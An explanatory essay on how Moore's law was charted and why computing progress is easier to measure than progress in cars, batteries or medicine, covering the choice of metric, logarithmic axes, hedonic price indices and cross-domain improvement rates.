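# Why Computing Trends Are Easier to Plot than Other Technology Trends, and How the Choice of Metric Shapes Apparent Exponential Growth

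## What does it take to plot a technology's progress?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip, or integrated circuit, doubles at a regular interval, which engineers now usually put at two years. It began as a chart in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote the article after the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of his industry. The article predicted that the number of components on a chip would rise from some 50 or 60 to 65,000 by 1975.

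Computing has many charts like this one, showing decades of steady doubling, while other technologies have fewer. Why are such charts so easy to make for computing, and what can a forecaster conclude from them? The answers depend on how people chart progress, and Moore left an unusually full account of how he made his chart.

### What Moore counted

Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least, rather than the largest number that Fairchild could fit on a chip or the average number. Readers often overlook this detail, as the chip engineer Chris Mack pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. On a chip with few components, adding another lowers the cost per component because more components share the cost of the silicon and the package. Past a certain number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again.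 Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, put the cheapest point at about ten components in 1962. By 1965 it had reached about 50.

Moore had only five data points, which he called "my few data points" in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006). The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four in *The End of Moore's Law*, because the 1959 point is a single transistor, not an integrated circuit. Moore thought it belonged because the later chips grew out of that transistor's design. The last point was a chip that Fairchild still had in the laboratory.

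Moore's article did not name the devices. More than fifty years later, Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, worked out what they probably were from a sheet of Moore's notepaper and an old photograph. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* lists the component counts. The 1963 count is inferred from the height of its point on the chart.

| Year | Device | Components | Logarithm to base 2 | Multiple of the previous point |
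|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 | |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 2.8 | 7 (over three years) |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (one-bit store) | 34 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

From 1962 to 1965 the count grew by a factor of 8.3, almost exactly doubling every year, so Moore's summary of his points was fair. But it was sensitive to a single count. If the 1965 chip had held 32 components instead of about 64, a line drawn from 1959 would have shown a doubling every 1.2 years, and the forecast for 1975 would have been about 10,000 components.

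### The choices behind the line

Plotting a trend requires choosing a quantity, a unit, a set of products, a range of dates and a type of axis. According to The Technium's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Moore was tracking the number of transistors made, the cost of each, the number of pins on a chip, the speed of its logic and the number of components per wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips). Components per chip was the one that fell on a neat curve. A person who tracks several quantities and publishes the neatest will tend to find neat trends. But Moore also had an economic reason for his choice, because he wanted to persuade customers that integration would make electronics cheap, and the cheapest number of components per chip bore directly on that.

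Moore's unit, the "component", could be a transistor, a resistor, a diode or a capacitor. The half-shift register in the table had ten transistors and eight resistors, so counting only transistors would have given 10 instead of 18. By the mid-1970s, Laws notes, a newer type of circuit had eliminated most of the resistors, and people switched to counting transistors without renaming the law.

Dates matter most when a series is short or starts from almost nothing. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the record speeds of aircraft. The Technium gives 6.8 kilometres per hour for the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and 1,215 for the record fifty years later, a doubling every 6.7 years. But the Wrights had reached 60 kilometres per hour by 1905, and starting from that point gives a doubling time of 11 years.

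The speed chart also plots records, so its line can never go down. The products people use may improve more slowly than the record, or get worse for a while, without the chart showing it. The choice of which products to count is the one that changed along Moore's own line.

### The 1975 revision

Moore, by then a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, returned to his chart in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). His forecast had done well. His newest point was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which he counted as about 32,000 components. That was half of the 65,000 he had predicted, but only one doubling short after sixteen years of growth from a single transistor.

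He then asked where the growth had come from. Since 1959, chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had increased component density about 32 times. Together, these explained a 640-fold increase in components per chip, but annual doubling required an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had removed wasted space. His new memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a design with almost nothing between its storage sites, so there was little wasted space left to remove. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

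The two-year figure is partly a result of rounding. A factor of 640 over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one about every 21 months. Moore later explained that larger chips and finer lines accounted for closer to 60 percent of the progress, but he had called it half because he did not trust the data any further. Halving the number of doublings turns one every year into one every two years. He also found that the steeper line he would have drawn without rounding would have fitted the next twenty years better.

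Moore also got the timing wrong. He expected annual doubling to last about five more years because Intel was developing larger CCD memories. "I knew too much," he wrote. Stray radiation from the packaging turned out to erase bits in these memories, so Intel dropped them, and the slower rate began immediately.

Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, makes the more serious complaint that Moore plotted the chips with the cheapest components in 1965 but the most complex chips on the market in 1975, without remarking on the change. Moore's argument for treating the two as nearly the same was that costs rise so steeply past the level of complexity where components are cheapest that nobody would build a much more complex chip. That may have been true in the 1960s, but it did not stay true for long. Tuomi points out that in a chart Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips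 lay between ten and a thousand times below the line, which by then described the most complex chips rather than typical ones.

The type of chip changed too. Mollick's (2006) history of Moore's law describes how memory chips displaced processors on the chart by the early 1980s because their repeating cells made them the densest chips available. According to Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum, the count doubled about every 18 months for memory chips and about every two years for processors. Over a decade, that multiplies the memory count by about 100 and the processor count by 32. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, and that its apparent accuracy depends on the replacements. This seems right about the wording of the law, but the underlying growth was enormous on every version of the count.

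### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in every equal period. In symbols,

q(t) = q₀ · e^(kt)

where q₀ is the value at the start, t is the time elapsed and k is the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time after which e^(kT) equals 2, so

T = ln 2 / k

or about 0.693 divided by k.

Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and by 2021 a leading processor had over 50 billion, about 22 million times as many. That is a little over 24 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years and a few weeks. The growth rate k is about 0.34, which means an increase of 40 percent a year. Over so many doublings, the choice of the last chip hardly matters, since one with half as many transistors would lengthen the doubling time by about a month. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) charts average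 counts where others chart records, and also shows them doubling about every two years for more than half a century.

On an ordinary axis this history is almost unreadable. The last doubling alone takes up half the height of the chart, and the first fifteen or so lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiples, so that the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from a million to two million. Taking logarithms of the formula shows what happens to the curve:

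log₂ q(t) = log₂ q₀ + t/T

This is a straight line that rises by one unit in each doubling time. Moore labelled his axis in these units, with the 1965 chip near 6 and the forecast for 1975 at 16. He conceded that this "rather obscure" scale made it hard to see that he was predicting a rise from sixty components to sixty thousand. By 1995 he was observing that people applied the name Moore's law to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that formed a straight line on this kind of plot.

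Growth that starts out exponentially can still level off. The usual model is the S-curve, or sigmoid, and its simplest form is

q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the moment at which the quantity reaches half of it. The percentage growth rate at any time is k(1 − q/L). When q is a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at nine tenths of its original rate, and on a logarithmic axis the bend is easy to miss in scattered data. Early points therefore say little about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

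Sometimes simple arithmetic reveals a limit to growth that isn't visible in the data. Moore calculated that the semiconductor industry's sales were about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986. On the same trend, they would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025, and the entire world economy by the middle of the century. He could therefore say that growth had to slow without knowing what would slow it. He had been less careful in 1975, when he wrote that silicon wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips on them and would continue to grow. A colleague at Intel later told him that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by the year 2000. The wafers in use when Moore told the story measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

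### When "twice as good" means something

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say one value is twice another, which is true for a count of components but not for many other numbers. The standard account of the difference comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure human sensation. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed sorting scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

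An ordinal scale records only rank, as in his example of the hardness scale for minerals. Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, so three successive products that score 1, 2 and 3 could also score 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 10 and 11. The same progress can therefore look steady, exponential or nearly finished.

On an interval scale differences have meaning as well, but the zero is a convention, so ratios depend on where it is set. Temperature in Celsius works this way. The number for a day at 20 degrees Celsius is twice that for a day at 10, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. Test scores often have the same defect. Suppose a machine scores 100, 200 and 400 in successive years, doubling each time. If the people who set the test had placed their zero 100 points lower, the same performances would score 200, 300 and 500, and the scores would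 no longer double each year.

A ratio scale has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary, as with inches and feet. Changing the unit multiplies every value by the same constant, which does not change ratios or doubling times. Stevens held that one may properly take logarithms only on ratio scales, and he named counting as the foremost of them. A logarithmic chart of components per chip, which is a count, is therefore valid. Calendar dates, on the horizontal axis, form only an interval scale, but that is enough because the growth formula uses the time between dates, and Stevens noted that periods of time have meaningful ratios.

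Statisticians have disputed this scheme from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that using it to decide which analyses to allow ignores decades of criticism of the scheme and progress in data analysis. Stevens admitted that researchers often got useful results by averaging ordinal data, which his rules forbade. But the dispute is about which statistics analysts may compute, and whichever side is right, a doubling time that changes when someone moves an arbitrary zero is a problem.

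### From parts to performance

Component counts are on a ratio scale, but a chip can have twice as many components as another without doing anything twice as well. Buyers care more about what a computer does than how many transistors it has, so researchers who compare technologies often prefer a functional performance metric. This measures what a technology does for its users, usually divided by something scarce that it uses up, such as money, mass or volume. Examples are bits stored per cubic centimetre and energy stored per kilogram of battery. Koh and Magee extended this approach to energy technology in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*.

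If the scarce input is money, the metric is price-performance, which is performance per unit of money, adjusted for inflation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used one such measure, calculations per second per $1,000, to plot the progress of computing back to about 1900. The Technium describes how his curve passes through mechanical and relay-based calculators, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reaches the integrated circuit. Moore's count could not extend back that far, since most of those machines had no chips. But price-performance is harder to interpret, because a ratio can rise for more than one reason. A computer whose price-performance has doubled may be twice as fast at the same price or half the price at the same speed, and a buyer who needs the speed cannot tell which from the chart.

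## Why is computing easier to measure than other technologies?

A quantity is easy to plot over several decades if it meets five conditions. People can count it. Its units are interchangeable, so adding them up makes sense. The unit keeps its meaning from one generation of devices to the next. The quantity is far from any limit. Finally, manufacturers publish it, so researchers don't have to take old machines apart to measure it.

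Stored bits come closest to meeting all five. A bit on a punched card and a bit on a flash drive both record one choice between two possibilities, the scale has no upper limit, and manufacturers print the capacity on the box. But a count of bits doesn't measure how fast a computer can read them or how long they last, so a reel of tape and a memory chip of the same capacity are not substitutes.

Transistors are a slightly worse unit of measurement. They can be counted, and the number per chip doubled repeatedly over fifty years without reaching a ceiling. But a transistor in a memory cell has a different function from one in a processor, and Moore's original count also included resistors. The figures were not always public either, so Laws had to reconstruct Moore's.

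Cars have no comparable quantity to count. Fuel economy is probably the best single candidate. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975 (Text Only)*, the average new American vehicle went 106 percent further on a gallon in 2024 than in 1975. This is 1.5 percent growth a year, or a doubling time of about 47 years. Over the same period, horsepower rose by 98 percent and weight by 9 percent, so much of the improvement in engines went into power, which a chart of fuel economy doesn't show. The meaning of miles per gallon has also changed, because the agency converts the electricity used by electric cars and plug-in hybrids into an equivalent amount of gasoline. Including these vehicles raises the 2024 average from 25.6 to 27.2 miles per gallon (EPA 2026).

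Batteries are hard to compare on a single measure. A watt-hour of stored energy is the same in any battery, but users also care about volume, weight and price, and no single battery is best on all three. Koh and Magee, who found data and suitable metrics harder to find for energy than for information, plotted watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. Lithium batteries led per litre and per kilogram from about 1980, but the lead-acid battery, invented in 1859, still led per dollar when their data ended in 2005. Some improvements that mattered to users fall outside all three measures. Engineers developed the nickel-cadmium battery partly because lead-acid batteries charged slowly and delivered uneven power, and nickel-metal hydride partly because of environmental objections to nickel-cadmium.

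Medical treatments meet almost none of the conditions that make a technology easy to measure. Researchers can count the patients who are alive five years after diagnosis, but one survivor may be healthy and another bedridden. The count can also rise when doctors start to find the disease earlier, because patients then live longer after diagnosis even if the treatment does nothing for them. Companies publish trial results, but these are hard to compare because trials differ in their patients and comparison treatments. Success rates also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a treatment that already saves 60 percent of patients can never double its rate.

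### Adding up a car

Cars, batteries and medical treatments all improve in several ways at once, at different speeds, and there is no natural unit for adding the improvements together. A hypothetical car might change as follows over twenty years.

| Attribute | At the start | After 20 years | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (km/h) | 150 | 180 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Safety (million km driven per occupant killed) | 50 | 200 | 4.0 | 7.2% |
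| Fuel economy (km per litre) | 12 | 18 | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Comfort (rating by a panel) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.4% |

One common way to combine such figures is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each multiple to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A parent might give safety half the weight, fuel economy and comfort a fifth each, and speed a tenth:

1.2^0.1 × 4^0.5 × 1.5^0.2 × 1.6^0.2 = 2.43

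Someone who drives fast and alone might give speed 40 percent, comfort 30, fuel economy 20 and safety 10:

1.2^0.4 × 4^0.1 × 1.5^0.2 × 1.6^0.3 = 1.54

The car improves by 4.5 percent a year by the parent's weights and 2.2 percent by the fast driver's, so its quality doubles in 16 years for the parent and 32 for the fast driver. After fifty years at these rates, it would be nine times as good for the parent and three times as good for the fast driver. Neither is making a mistake, and other weights can give any growth rate between 0.9 and 7.2 percent a year.

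The comfort rating adds to the problem because its zero is arbitrary. If the panel had rated the two cars 2 and 5 instead of 5 and 8, the gap between them would have been the same, but the fast driver's rate would have been 2.9 percent a year instead of 2.2.

The choice of weights matters unless every attribute improves at the same rate, so economists and engineers have looked for ways to set the weights without relying on the analyst's judgment.

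### Taking the weights from prices

Economists mostly use hedonic regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. This statistical method estimates from market prices how much buyers pay for each attribute of a product, and it is the basis of the hedonic price index. Zvi Griliches applied it to American four-door sedans in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles* (1961).

He began with the list prices and specifications of between 50 and 103 models for each of nine years between 1937 and 1960. For each year he then fitted an equation of the form

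log(price) = a₀ + a₁ × horsepower + a₂ × weight + a₃ × length + … + u

where u is whatever the listed attributes do not explain. Further terms recorded whether a model had, for example, a V-8 engine or power steering as standard. With natural logarithms, a₁ is roughly the percentage by which one more horsepower raises the price when the other attributes stay the same. Griliches called such figures implicit prices.

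Putting a later car's specifications into the equation for an earlier year gives an estimate of what that car would have cost then. If a model's price has risen by 33 percent, but its better specifications would have added 40 percent under the earlier equation, dividing 1.33 by 1.40 gives 0.95, so the price for a given quality has fallen by 5 percent. The 40 percent measures technical progress, with weights that the analyst did not choose.

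The analyst still has to choose which year's implicit prices to use as weights. Between 1950 and 1960 the average horsepower in Griliches's sample rose from 115 to 211 while the implicit price of horsepower fell. Better quality accounted for the entire rise in car prices over the decade at 1950 implicit prices, but only a little over half of it at 1960 implicit prices. The weights can also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. Griliches's later paper with Makoto Ohta, *Automobile Prices and Quality*, describes how the fuel price rises of 1973 and 1979 altered the implicit prices of weight, engine size and mileage.

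Griliches acknowledged other weaknesses. Heavy cars tend to be long and powerful, so it is hard to separate the effects of weight, length and power on price in the regression, and he thought all three might be aspects of one quality, size. He left out gasoline mileage, handling and durability because he had no convenient data on them. The method also counts any feature people pay more for as an improvement, whether or not paying more is sensible. If garments with one union label sell for 5 percent more than unlabelled ones, and garments with three labels for 15 percent more, a hedonic index will treat a second label as an improvement even if the cloth is identical.

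### Taking the weights from dates

Prices are a poor guide to technological progress in products like fighter jets, which have few buyers and no ordinary market. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded to advise the US armed forces, Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson developed an alternative measure for aircraft turbine engines. Their method belongs to technometrics, the measurement of technological change.

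They pictured each design as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. At any date, designers can give up some of one attribute to get more of another, and the best designs they can reach form a surface. Progress means moving to a higher surface, where they can have more of one attribute without losing any of the others. The analyst finds these surfaces with a regression much like Griliches's. The main difference, as Coccia (2018) points out in *Measurement of the evolution of technology*, is that the equation predicts the calendar year instead of the price. Nelson and Timson (1974), in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, found that including the predicted date at which an engine would pass its 150-hour qualification test improved their estimates of engine costs.

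A worked case shows what such an equation looks like. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, took a model by the forecaster Joseph Martino and fitted it to the 19 American fighters that first flew before 1960:

year of first flight = 1937.4 + 6.9 × top speed (in multiples of the speed of sound) + 4.0 × average flying hours between failures + 0.0027 × payload (in pounds) + 0.34 × range (in miles) of missiles for targets beyond sight

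An extra multiple of the speed of sound is therefore worth 6.9 years of progress, and an extra thousand pounds of payload is worth 2.7 years. The equation explains 94 percent of the variation in the early aircraft's dates. But the weights again depend on the period. In Martino's fit to all 26 fighters up to 1982, a mile of missile range was worth only 0.18 years, about half as much as in the equation for the early aircraft.

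The equation was wrong by more than six years on average when applied to seven fighters that flew between 1967 and 1982. Two of them, the F-14 and the F-5E, first flew in 1971. From their specifications, the equation dated the F-14 to 1963 and the F-5E to 1976, which would make the F-5E far more advanced. But the F-5E had achieved its good figures by sacrificing range, which the equation did not include. Its range was only 120 miles, shorter than that of any of the 19 earlier aircraft. Martino had 17 attributes to choose from but could use only four, because there were so few aircraft and the attributes rose together. Inman and colleagues also tried a method without fixed weights, which compares each aircraft with the best combination of its predecessors. The average error fell to under four years, but this method also left out range, and it dated the F-5E even later, to 1978.

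Other proposals change how progress is calculated or how attributes are grouped. Devendra Sahal, whose work Coccia summarises, treated the products of each period as a cloud of points and measured progress by the distance from one cloud to the next. The weights in this method come from how the attributes vary together. Saviotti and Metcalfe's *A theoretical approach to the construction of technological output indicators* (1984) divides attributes into a product's technical features, the services it performs for its user and the methods of making it. This distinction is useful for Moore's law because a transistor is a technical feature, while a finished calculation is a service.

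After estimating equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, Alexander himself eventually concluded, in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (Alexander and Mitchell, 1984), that omitted attributes made the approach unreliable as a measure of technological change. Assumptions about quality can greatly affect the results. When Dei Rossi (1970), in *Measuring Price and Productivity Change in the Aircraft Industry*, assumed that aircraft quality rose by about 12 percent a year, the trends in both price and productivity disappeared.

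### Computers have many attributes too

Computing avoids these problems only when the chart shows bits or transistors. A computer's speed is much harder to measure. For a long time the standard unit was millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which is the processor's clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles an instruction takes. But instructions differ between processors. The economist William Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that some processors have 200 to 400 kinds of instruction and others only 30 to 50. A processor with simple instructions may execute twice as many per second as another and still be slower, because it needs three instructions to do what the other does in one.

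Engineers therefore turned to benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. One widely used set, SPEC CPU2000, includes chess, file compression and quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics. Most benchmarks still have the weighting problem, because they give every task equal weight regardless of how much people use it.

Different benchmarks can also give different growth rates. Nordhaus and Eric Weese compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers from late 1998 to late 1999. The benchmarks ranked the machines almost identically, but performance per dollar rose by 38 percent a year on SYSmark98 and by 24 percent on WorldBench. (These are values of k, the growth rate in the exponential formula, as are all of Nordhaus's rates below.) The publishers could not explain the gap, but it may have been noise, because with only eleven months of data each rate had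 a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A longer comparison, from 1992 to 2002, is harder to dismiss. Performance per dollar rose by 52 percent a year on WorldBench and by 62 percent on Nordhaus's own index. Over ten years, those rates produce 180-fold and 490-fold improvements, though the two series covered different machines.

Even in computing, attributes do not always rise together. In Nordhaus's data, the median 1980s machine had only twice the computing power and half the memory of the median 1970s machine, probably because small personal computers had entered the sample. The cost of a given amount of computing power still fell by a factor of about 12.

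Hedonic indices raise a further difficulty, because people buy computers for more than computing. For personal computers in the 1990s and early 2000s, the US government's index fell by 29 percent a year after inflation, an academic hedonic index fell by 38 percent, and Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 58 percent. Nordhaus attributes the gap partly to the processor being only a fraction of a computer's price. In late 2005, a Dell computer cost $809 and its processor cost $218. The rest of the price covered drives, ports, software, assembly and a case, not all of which can be expected to improve at the pace of Moore's law.

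### From the clerk to the microprocessor

Nordhaus built a series on computing power that runs from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. His unit was the power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

For the oldest devices, Nordhaus had to rely on scraps of evidence. A 1909 booklet from the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that a clerk using its machine could add a column of figures in a minute and a half, compared with nine minutes by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, which put the abacus at about four and a half times the speed of hand calculation. Japanese licensing examinations suggested that an ordinary abacus user was only about 10 percent faster than someone working by hand. Many early machines could not multiply, so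 Nordhaus assumed that their users multiplied by repeated addition.

To compare these devices with electronic computers, he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. The numerator represents the information in each operation, and the denominator is the average time an operation takes, assuming that additions are seven times as common as multiplications. For computers from the mid-1940s to the 1970s, Nordhaus also used MIPS ratings and a formula that Kenneth Knight of RAND had calibrated on real applications. For later machines, he used benchmarks. Machines rated on both an older and a newer measure make it possible to convert between the two. For example, the VAX 11-780 is rated at one MIPS by convention, and on Nordhaus's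 scale it equals about 150 million people calculating by hand.

A chain like this could accumulate errors, since nobody ever ran the same task at both ends. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell came out 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation under Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful under the chained index. The agreement is close, but it covers only arithmetic and depends partly on the formula. The Dell's times alone give a speed gain of about 46 billion. The remaining factor of ten comes from the formula's numerator, which rises with memory and word length.

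Computing power grew about 2 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Its cost fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Most of the change came after 1945, when performance improved by an average of 45 percent a year.

Nordhaus's statistical test places the break in the trend at 1944, about when his index switches from addition time to other measures. The switch probably did not create the break, because between 1900 and 1978 the index grew at almost the same rate as the speed of addition alone. It is less certain that there was a sudden break at all. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six other long series on computing and communications, and could not tell whether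 two exponentials joined at a break fitted better than a smooth curve with a steadily shrinking doubling time.

The index also leaves out portability, reliability and network connections. A benchmark can include only tasks that computers of its time can do, so it doesn't measure the benefit of making new kinds of tasks possible. Nordhaus thought that, if anything, his figures understated progress for this reason.

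His three totals differ by a factor of 36, but over 156 years they correspond to growth rates of 18, 19 and 21 percent a year. Estimates for some of the earliest machines differ by a factor of three, and an error of that size at the start of the series would change the growth rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The fuel economy of American cars roughly doubled in half a century, so a threefold error there would be larger than the entire improvement.

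## Does computing really improve faster, or is it only measured better?

A fair comparison of how fast technologies improve needs technologies that do similar jobs and measures built in the same way. Comparing calculations per second with miles per gallon cannot show whether computers improve faster than cars, because the two machines do different jobs. Koh and Magee, at MIT, came close to a fair comparison. In 2006 they charted how well people had been able to store, transport and transform information since the nineteenth century, and in 2008 they did the same for energy.

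In Koh and Magee's scheme, batteries store energy as magnetic tape stores information. Power lines correspond to telegraph and data cables, and engines, which turn one form of energy into another, correspond to calculators. For each measure, they took the best value that any device had reached in each period, much as the Air Force did with its speed records, and fitted an exponential curve. Most of the series start between 1850 and 1896, and all end between 2002 and 2005.

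| Function | Information | Growth per year | Energy | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Bits per unit of volume | 20.8% | Watt-hours per litre | 3.7% |
| | | | Watt-hours per kilogram | 2.8% |
| Store, by cost | Bits per dollar | 26.2% | Watt-hours per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transport | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Watts × kilometres | 13.2% |
| Transport, by cost | Bandwidth per cable length per dollar | 19.1% | Watts × kilometres per dollar | 4.3% |
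| Transform | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Watts per litre | 4.6% |
| | | | Watts per kilogram | 5.3% |
| Transform, by cost | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | Watts per dollar | 6.4% |

Information technology improved by 19 to 37 percent a year and energy technology by 3 to 13 percent. On every comparable measure, information technology improved 1.4 to 8.5 times as fast. These differences compound, so a quantity growing by 3 percent a year becomes 19 times as large in a century, while one growing by 20 percent becomes 83 million times as large.

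Information technology improved faster than energy technology in every period for which Koh and Magee found data, and the bandwidth series starts with the telegraph in 1850. This is evidence against the popular explanation that energy technology is old and has used up its easy improvements, while information technology is young. The early progress in information technology was easy to overlook because it started from a low level. Mechanical and electronic storage had been improving exponentially for about 80 years before it held more information per dollar than printed paper, around 1990.

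### How much the gap depends on the metric

The gap is narrowest for transport, where the energy measure grew by 13.2 percent a year. Koh and Magee call this measure powered distance, and it is the power a line carries multiplied by the line's length. It isn't divided by cost or materials, so a utility can raise it by building a bigger line. When they divided it by construction cost, the growth rate fell to 4.3 percent. Over the 116 years of data, powered distance grew more than a million-fold, but powered distance per dollar grew less than 150-fold. Koh and Magee believe this difference is real, because more power, higher voltages and longer distances all make a line more expensive. But they had to estimate many of the costs, and they describe the reliability of these estimates as low.

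Calculations per second and bandwidth have the same weakness, since anyone can get more of either by paying for a bigger machine or a second cable. But dividing by cost makes little difference for information. The rate for calculation falls from 37 to 31 percent, and the rate for transport stays at 19 percent. So power lines improved mainly by getting bigger and more expensive, but information technology did not. Measured per dollar, information improved four to nine times as fast as energy.

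Engine power per dollar grew by 6.4 percent a year on average between 1896 and 2002, but hardly at all in the last 60 years of that period. None of the other 13 measures levelled off so clearly. Koh and Magee suspect that engines kept improving in ways that power per dollar doesn't measure. Manufacturers had to make engines quieter, cleaner and more economical, which may have raised the cost of each watt.

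Omissions like this make energy technology seem to improve more slowly than it does, but they are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Koh and Magee's 55 years of battery price data, stored energy per dollar rose about fivefold. To match the growth rate of bits per dollar over that period, batteries would have needed unmeasured improvements, such as faster charging and longer life, amounting to a further factor of more than 60,000.

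### Slow progress and missing metrics

Koh and Magee found no published measure of progress in transporting energy, so they devised their own. They suggest that energy technology lacks metrics because it improves slowly. Buyers can usually ignore an improvement of 3 percent a year, which adds up to only 16 percent after five years. But a machine that improves by 31 percent a year is nearly four times as good after five years, so buyers and manufacturers have to keep track.

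If they are right, computing is well measured partly because it improves quickly, and we shouldn't distrust the plots just because they are easy to make. But people also keep records for other reasons. The EPA tracks fuel economy, which improves slowly, because drivers and governments care about fuel costs and pollution.

### From two technologies to nearly all of them

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) extended the comparison to 28 technological domains. A domain is a set of devices that perform one function using one body of knowledge, such as electric motors or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An exponential curve fitted the data well in all 28, but the growth rates ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year. Chips improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Some domains outside computing and communications also improved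 quickly. IPWatchdog lists 3-D printing and MRI alongside optical and wireless communications, and puts batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines among the slower domains.

This comparison included only domains whose performance someone had recorded over many years, so it left out the technologies that are hardest to measure. By the time of a later study, researchers had measured 30 domains, which covered less than 15 percent of US patents, according to MIT News.

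That later study, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), used patents to estimate the missing rates. It built on *Quantitative Determination Of Technological Improvement* (Benson and Magee, 2014), which found that, in the domains with measured performance, technologies improved faster when later patents quickly cited their new ones. The correlation was 0.76, so early citations account for about 58 percent of the variation in improvement rates. Singh and colleagues sorted US patents into 1,757 domains and estimated each domain's rate from its patents' position in the citation network. Their estimates run from about 2 percent a year to more than 200 percent, and most of the fastest domains are types of software.

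This agrees with the direct measurements, but it is weaker evidence. The fastest measured domain improved by 65 percent a year, so an estimate of 200 percent is far outside the range in which anyone has checked the method. Citation habits may also differ between fields. If software patents receive early citations for legal or commercial reasons, the method will overstate how fast software improves.

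Patents are more useful for testing one simple explanation of the gap, that computing improves faster because more people work on it. Benson's *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics* found no correlation across the 28 domains between the number of patents and the rate of improvement. The number of patents is a crude measure of effort, but if effort were the main cause of the gap, we would expect some correlation.

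### Why a bit can keep shrinking

A more promising explanation is physical. Brooks compares a bit to a pile of sand on a table. If it only matters whether there is a pile, half as much sand works just as well, and so does half of that. Similarly, a circuit only has to detect whether a voltage is present, so engineers can keep reducing the number of atoms and electrons that represent a bit. A battery is different because its purpose is to store energy, and a given amount of energy needs a certain number of atoms to hold it. Moore made an exception for energy storage in his 1965 article.

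Shrinking components also brings unusually large gains on a flat chip, because halving a component's length and width makes room for four in the space of one. Brooks calculates that 25 doublings in the number of components, a 33-million-fold increase, require manufacturing equipment about 5,800 times as precise.

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) compared technologies by asking how performance changes with the size s of the part that engineers are trying to improve. On a chip, the switching speed of transistors rises in proportion to 1/s, and the number that fit in a given area rises in proportion to 1/s². Calculations per second in a given volume rise at least as fast as 1/s³, so shrinking the transistors by 21 percent is enough to double that rate.

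A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, or s³ for a furnace of linear size s, while its cost grows mainly with its surface area, or s². Capacity per dollar is therefore proportional to s, and doubling it takes a furnace twice as large in every dimension, with eight times the volume. Combustion engines gain even less from a change in size, because their power per litre is roughly A − B/s, where A stands for the power generated and B for the heat lost through the surface. As the engine grows, B/s shrinks towards zero and the gain from further growth disappears.

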